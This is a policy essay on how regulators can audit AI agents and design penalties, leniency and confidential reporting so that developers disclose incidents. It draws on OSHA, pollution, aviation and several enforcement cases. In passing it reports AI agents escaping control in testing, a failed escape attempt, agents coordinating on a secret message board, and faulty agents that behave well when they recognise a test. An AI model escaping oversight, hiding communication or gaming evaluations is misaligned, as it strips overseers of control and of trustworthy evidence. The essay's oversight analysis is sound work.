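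On-site access protects secrets by keeping the material in the company's building. The examiner works on the company's equipment and takes away only what the two sides have agreed. A secure enclave uses hardware instead. It runs the examiner's test and the company's model together in a sealed part of a computer, where neither side can read the other's material, and releases only agreed results. Because the company can't see the test, it can't train the model to pass it.

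Both arrangements leave the company with a good deal of control. It may decide which records to bring into the room and what examiners can take out, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research investigated its agents. It could also show examiners a different model from the one its customers use. Examiners could guard against this by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in the room with one from the system that serves customers. A court could settle disputes over redactions, as EU courts already can when a company claims trade secrecy about an automated decision.

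### What would show that access is enough

A regulator could find out by experiment how much access an audit needs. It would commission a set of claims agents, plant faults in some of them, and give equally skilled teams of auditors different kinds of access. A kind of access would be sufficient if the teams that had it found nearly all the faults, rarely flagged a sound agent, and did about as well as teams that could see more. A team that found all of 60 planted faults would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. If 10% of agents were unsafe, and auditors missed 5% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, about 0.6% of the agents that passed would be unsafe.

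The planted faults would have to include kinds that the auditors had never practised on, because Goyal's probes failed on unfamiliar lies. Some of the faulty agents should also behave well whenever they recognise a test. The regulator could then check the auditors' estimates against real use by having experts review 400 random decisions from each working agent's logs. An auditor who had estimated that an agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims would fail this check if the experts found a rate of 10%.

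If the teams that saw only outputs did well on both checks, insurers and developers would have a good argument for keeping the rest private in audits of this kind. If those teams missed a third of the faults that others found, the regulator would know how much the secrecy weakens audits. If even the teams with full access missed most of the faults, Kolt's doubts about monitoring would be justified for these agents, and the regulator would do better to limit what the agents may decide than to pay for more audits.

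## Whether penalties change conduct or drive it out of sight

Most of an overseer's evidence about an AI agent comes from records that the company makes and keeps. If the company expects those records to lead to a fine, it has a reason to behave better but also to record less.

Supporters of penalties rely on Becker's condition, that a company complies when a violation is likely to cost more than it gains. They add that a penalty makes the punished company more careful (specific deterrence) and deters other companies that hear about it (general deterrence).

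Sceptics point out that a company usually learns of its own failures first and decides who else hears about them. OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and the California Attorney General used that number in announcing the lawsuit against the company. Seeing this, another developer may decide not to count such incidents, or not to record them at all.

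A larger fine can give a developer more reason to prevent incidents and also more reason to hide those that occur. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that carries a $100 million fine, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out if the developer doesn't report it. Reporting costs the developer $100 million, while staying quiet costs $20 million on average, so hiding the incident saves $80 million. If lawmakers double the fine, the average cost of a hidden incident rises to $40 million, which strengthens the incentive to prevent one. But the average saving from hiding it also doubles, to $160 million.

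### What happens after an inspection or a fine

California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. The inspected employers had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (Levine, 2012, testimony to Congress), and the researchers detected no harm to employment, sales or credit ratings.

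The injury figures came from compensation claims, so an employer couldn't make injuries appear to fall by leaving them out of its own log, though it could have discouraged claims. The result supports inspections that are certain to happen more than it supports large fines, because inspectors visited every employer in the first group, whatever fine followed. It doesn't show whether employers feared a second visit or learned from the inspector which machine was dangerous.

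Publicity can extend a penalty's effect to employers that nobody inspected. In 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about violations with fines of at least $40,000. It sent them to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming*, because a workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the first fine.

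After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one release did. Since the fines just above and below the cutoff were nearly equal, their size can't explain the difference. Johnson found signs that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, and the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and fewer local newspapers might reduce the effect. AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, so bad publicity may hurt them more than an insurer that uses an AI agent to handle claims. But OSHA was publicising violations that its inspectors had already found, so this evidence supports using publicity alongside inspections rather than in place of them.

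Pollution studies support the same conclusion. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the research and concluded that inspections and penalties reduce emissions as well as violations, so plants aren't just improving their records. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine on a pulp or paper mill cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds the following year. Most of the drop came from other mills, which had apparently learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement.

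These mills measure and report their own water pollution, so some of the improvement could be false. Lying in the reports is a crime that can carry a prison sentence, which gives some reason to trust the figures. In a later review, James Alm and Shimshack still considered deterrence important but concluded that it couldn't fully explain how polluters behave.

The fine may be the smallest part of what enforcement costs a company. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* reports that in fiscal year 2011, US environmental enforcement brought in $168 million in fines and required companies to spend about $19 billion on pollution control, more than a hundred times as much.

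### What companies hide

There is also evidence that people behave worse when nobody is measuring. Many American air monitors have run only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days and found particle pollution about 1.6% lower on the monitored days. The average difference is small, but it is what one would expect if some polluters waited for the monitor to switch off.

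In 2016, hackers stole data about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive disclosed the theft a year later. Uber then paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation. The existing investigation had probably made the new breach more tempting to hide. It's hard to know how common such concealment is, because the public only hears about the cases that are discovered.

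### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

Aviation regulators waive some penalties in exchange for information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

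The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no such power, has collected the reports for the FAA. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes her name and other identifying details and gives her proof that she filed. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent and she has had no others in the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

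People now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA uses them to issue warnings about hazards. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training have improved too, so nobody can say how much of the progress came from the reports.

Denmark offers better evidence that immunity makes people report. In 2001, it made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected aviation staff from punishment for most of what they reported. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) records that Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most such events must previously have gone unreported, since their number surely didn't rise 65-fold in a year. The figures don't show whether the extra reports prevented any accidents.

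### What confidentiality would buy for AI

A similar system for AI could collect near misses, which companies have little reason to disclose. OpenAI, for instance, had no duty to report its agent's failed escape attempt in May 2026. If it had sent a confidential report, other developers could have checked whether their own agents were attempting the same thing. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar escapes.

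If reports left out developers' names, customers couldn't avoid a developer with a bad record, outside researchers couldn't check the company's account, and regulators would lose the publicity that worked so well for OSHA. Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only about a dozen leading developers. For example, it would be hard to conceal which company was behind a report about 1,200 agents sharing a secret message board.

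Pilots with immunity also still have a reason to be careful, because they are on the plane. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company that developed it. Immunity for AI companies should therefore be narrower than immunity for pilots, and it shouldn't excuse a company from telling victims about the break-in.

California's SB 53 mixes the two approaches awkwardly. The state keeps companies' reports confidential, but the law doesn't guarantee lighter treatment for a company that reports its own failure. The public therefore bears most of the harm of secrecy, even though companies get only part of the incentive to be candid.

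### A ban and a fine in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed both a ban and a fine on OpenAI. On 30 March 2023, after press reports about a leak of ChatGPT users' data, it temporarily barred the company from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Twelve days later it agreed to suspend the ban and ordered a list of changes (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). ThePrint reports that ChatGPT returned after OpenAI had addressed several issues, including people's right to refuse having their data used for training.

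The fine came much later. In November 2024, the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign, accusing it of failing to report the leak, among other violations. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period. Press reports put its worldwide revenue for 2024 at about $3.7 billion, so the fine was about 0.4% of that, or a day and a half's revenue.

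In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become its official base in the EU in February 2024, while the case was still open, and the court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland's regulator. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision had been Europe's only final enforcement action on generative AI under the GDPR.

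The ban brought changes within weeks, while the fine led to sixteen months of argument and brought in no money. But the changes were fairly easy for OpenAI to make, and it badly wanted to return to the Italian market. A ban might have achieved less if the Garante had demanded something that threatened the whole product.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet so that police can identify people by their faces. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it roughly €100 million in total and ordered it to delete Europeans' data. Biometric Update puts its annual recurring revenue at $16 million, less than a sixth of the fines, and says the company is not profitable.

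By April 2025, Clearview had paid none of it, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The company appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty lets European regulators collect such fines in the United States. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the papers, nobody came to receive them. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had never expected payment and had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic value.

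Clearview had little need to hide, because a fine that nobody can collect doesn't deter. European regulators have therefore looked for people they can penalise. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and began examining whether the company's directors were personally liable. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, which could make it risky for Clearview's managers to travel to Europe. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. If that is true, the bans may have reduced its sales even though the fines cost it nothing.

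Clearview has fought harder in Britain, where it is contesting a fine of more than £7.5 million. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes a hearing in October 2026 about whether British privacy law covers the company at all. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The threat of that order probably matters more to the company than the fine.

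Even American plaintiffs have struggled to get money from Clearview. They agreed to a settlement that gave them a stake in the company's future value instead of cash. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that an appeals court has since thrown out the settlement, partly because it offered so little.

### Meta's settlement

The states' settlement with Meta combined a large payment with changes to the company's products. The states sued in 2023, alleging that Instagram and Facebook harmed children and that Meta misled the public about the harm. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. CyberInsider puts the payment at $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, which Meta will pay over ten years.

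Even the full $17.1 billion is 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. Spread evenly over the ten years, it would equal about three days' revenue a year. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, calculates that the settlement is 1.17% of the company's market value.

The product changes may cost Meta more than the settlement payment. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. If competing platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block grows to nine hours. Making the stricter terms depend on competitors reduces Meta's risk of losing teenagers to platforms without limits.

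An independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" will check compliance and have the right to take concerns to the attorneys general, who can go to court. But Meta is to "bring on" the auditor, so it matters how much say the states have in the choice and whether they can stop Meta from replacing an auditor it dislikes.

The settlement also kept some evidence out of public view by ending the trial before Mark Zuckerberg could testify (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). A company that settles avoids further questions as well as a verdict. It is too early to say whether Meta's conduct has improved. A good test would be whether teenagers' total time on its apps falls, including time on accounts that give a false age.

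### Costs that are not fines

The same company may ignore one kind of cost and respond quickly to another. Overseers also differ in which costs they can bring about.

| Cost to the company | Who can trigger it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost permission to sell | Regulators that can ban or recall a product, and courts | They hesitate when many businesses depend on it |
| Delayed release | Regulators whose approval the company needs, and courts | Invited testers can only advise a delay |
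| Disclosure to investors | Securities regulators, and shareholders who sue | Investors may not care about harm to outsiders |
| Lost customers | Victims, journalists, red teams and auditors who publish; regulators that penalise buyers | Customers may have no good alternative |
| Criminal charges against managers | Prosecutors | Slow, and hard to prove |

Withholding permission can force a company to reveal what it has hidden. In 2015, American regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel cars until the company explained why its existing models polluted far more on the road than in tests. Volkswagen admitted only then that its software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The regulators didn't have to prove the fraud first, because the company couldn't sell the new cars without explaining the discrepancy.

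A share sale has a similar effect for a short time. American investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of its offering documents, and they don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them. In this setting, Anthropic told prospective investors about its accelerating research. A developer that isn't selling shares faces less of this pressure.

Lost customers are the only cost in the table that an overseer without legal power can cause on its own. But customers respond mainly to risks to themselves. An insurer might stop using an agent that leaks the company's data but keep one that wrongly refuses claims, because the refusals save it money.

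### Making it cheaper to confess

In the earlier example, the developer hides its incident because silence costs $20 million on average and a report costs $100 million. Suppose lawmakers halve the fine for companies that report promptly and raise it to $300 million for those that hide an incident. A report now costs $50 million, while silence costs $60 million on average (a 20% chance of a $300 million fine), so the developer reports. More generally, reporting is cheaper when the penalty after a report is less than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of detection.

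This leniency also strengthens deterrence. When the developer would have hidden an incident, it expected the incident to cost $20 million. It now expects to pay $50 million, because it pays the smaller fine every time and would usually have avoided the larger one. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the general theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The arrangement fails if the developer can't pay the $300 million or is beyond the regulator's reach, as Clearview is.

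Under American leniency policy since 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess automatically escapes prosecution if no investigation is under way. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that discoveries of cartels rose after the change and later fell below their earlier level. This is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, though other changes in enforcement may have contributed. Cartel members also fear that a partner will confess before they do. An AI developer has no such partner, but it may worry that an employee, a victim with good logs, or a cloud provider will report it first.

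Leniency shouldn't let a company keep what it gained by breaking the rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a penalty for companies that find, report and fix their own violations, but it can still recover the money they saved. A developer that skipped $10 million of safety tests could likewise owe the $10 million even if it reported the violation promptly.

Regulators can also be too lenient. The FAA has a programme that spares airlines from fines if they report and correct their own violations. In 2007, Southwest Airlines used it to report that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for days afterwards, and an FAA supervisor let it. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. An AI company that reports a fault in an agent should lose any leniency if it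 keeps running the agent before fixing the fault.

Some companies may respond by not looking for incidents, since they can't report what they don't know about. California's 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. A law would also need to require monitoring and logs, and to penalise a company whose monitoring was too poor to notice a serious escape.

Another option is to have one body investigate and another punish. When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it can't fine anybody. The law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, but other agencies and victims can still gather the underlying facts themselves. In September, 25 attorneys general asked Congress for federal AI investigators, who would also publish their findings.

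OpenAI was more open with METR and Redwood Research than with Bonta, which fits the argument for separation, but it also controlled the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation. An AI safety board would need a legal right to the evidence, or companies could limit its questions as much as they liked.

### Telling better conduct from better hiding

A fall in reported incidents after a new penalty could mean that companies have become more careful or more secretive. To tell which, someone has to find incidents without relying on the companies, for instance from victims' logs or random inspections, and check how many of them the companies had already reported.

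Suppose companies report 50 incidents in a year, and outsiders independently find 20, of which 10 were among the 50. That suggests companies report half of all incidents, so there were about 100. After lawmakers raise the penalty, reports fall to 25. If outsiders now find 10 incidents, 5 of them already reported, companies are still reporting half, and incidents have fallen to about 50. If outsiders still find 20, with only 5 already reported, companies are reporting a quarter of about 100 incidents, so the penalty has only led them to hide more.

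With so few incidents, the second result could easily be chance. Detecting a fall in the reporting rate from a half to a quarter would take nearly 60 outside discoveries in each period. The method also assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find the incidents that companies report than the ones they don't. But companies and outsiders may both notice the most dramatic incidents, which would make companies look more candid than they are.

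For agents in ordinary use, a regulator could create a known number of incidents. It might send insurers test claims designed to trigger an error that they must report, and count how many insurers report it. It could offer leniency to a random half of the insurers, and raise the penalty for concealment for half of those offered leniency and half of the rest, to measure how each change affects reporting. Experts could review a random sample of real claim refusals to see whether the agents were also making fewer mistakes.

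Nobody has published comparable data for AI agents. Developers could supply some of it now by disclosing how many times their agents escaped control in testing, how many hours of testing that covered, and what they counted as an escape. Without the hours and that definition, OpenAI's 80 incidents could mean that its agents are unusually dangerous or that it looks for incidents more carefully than competitors that have reported fewer.
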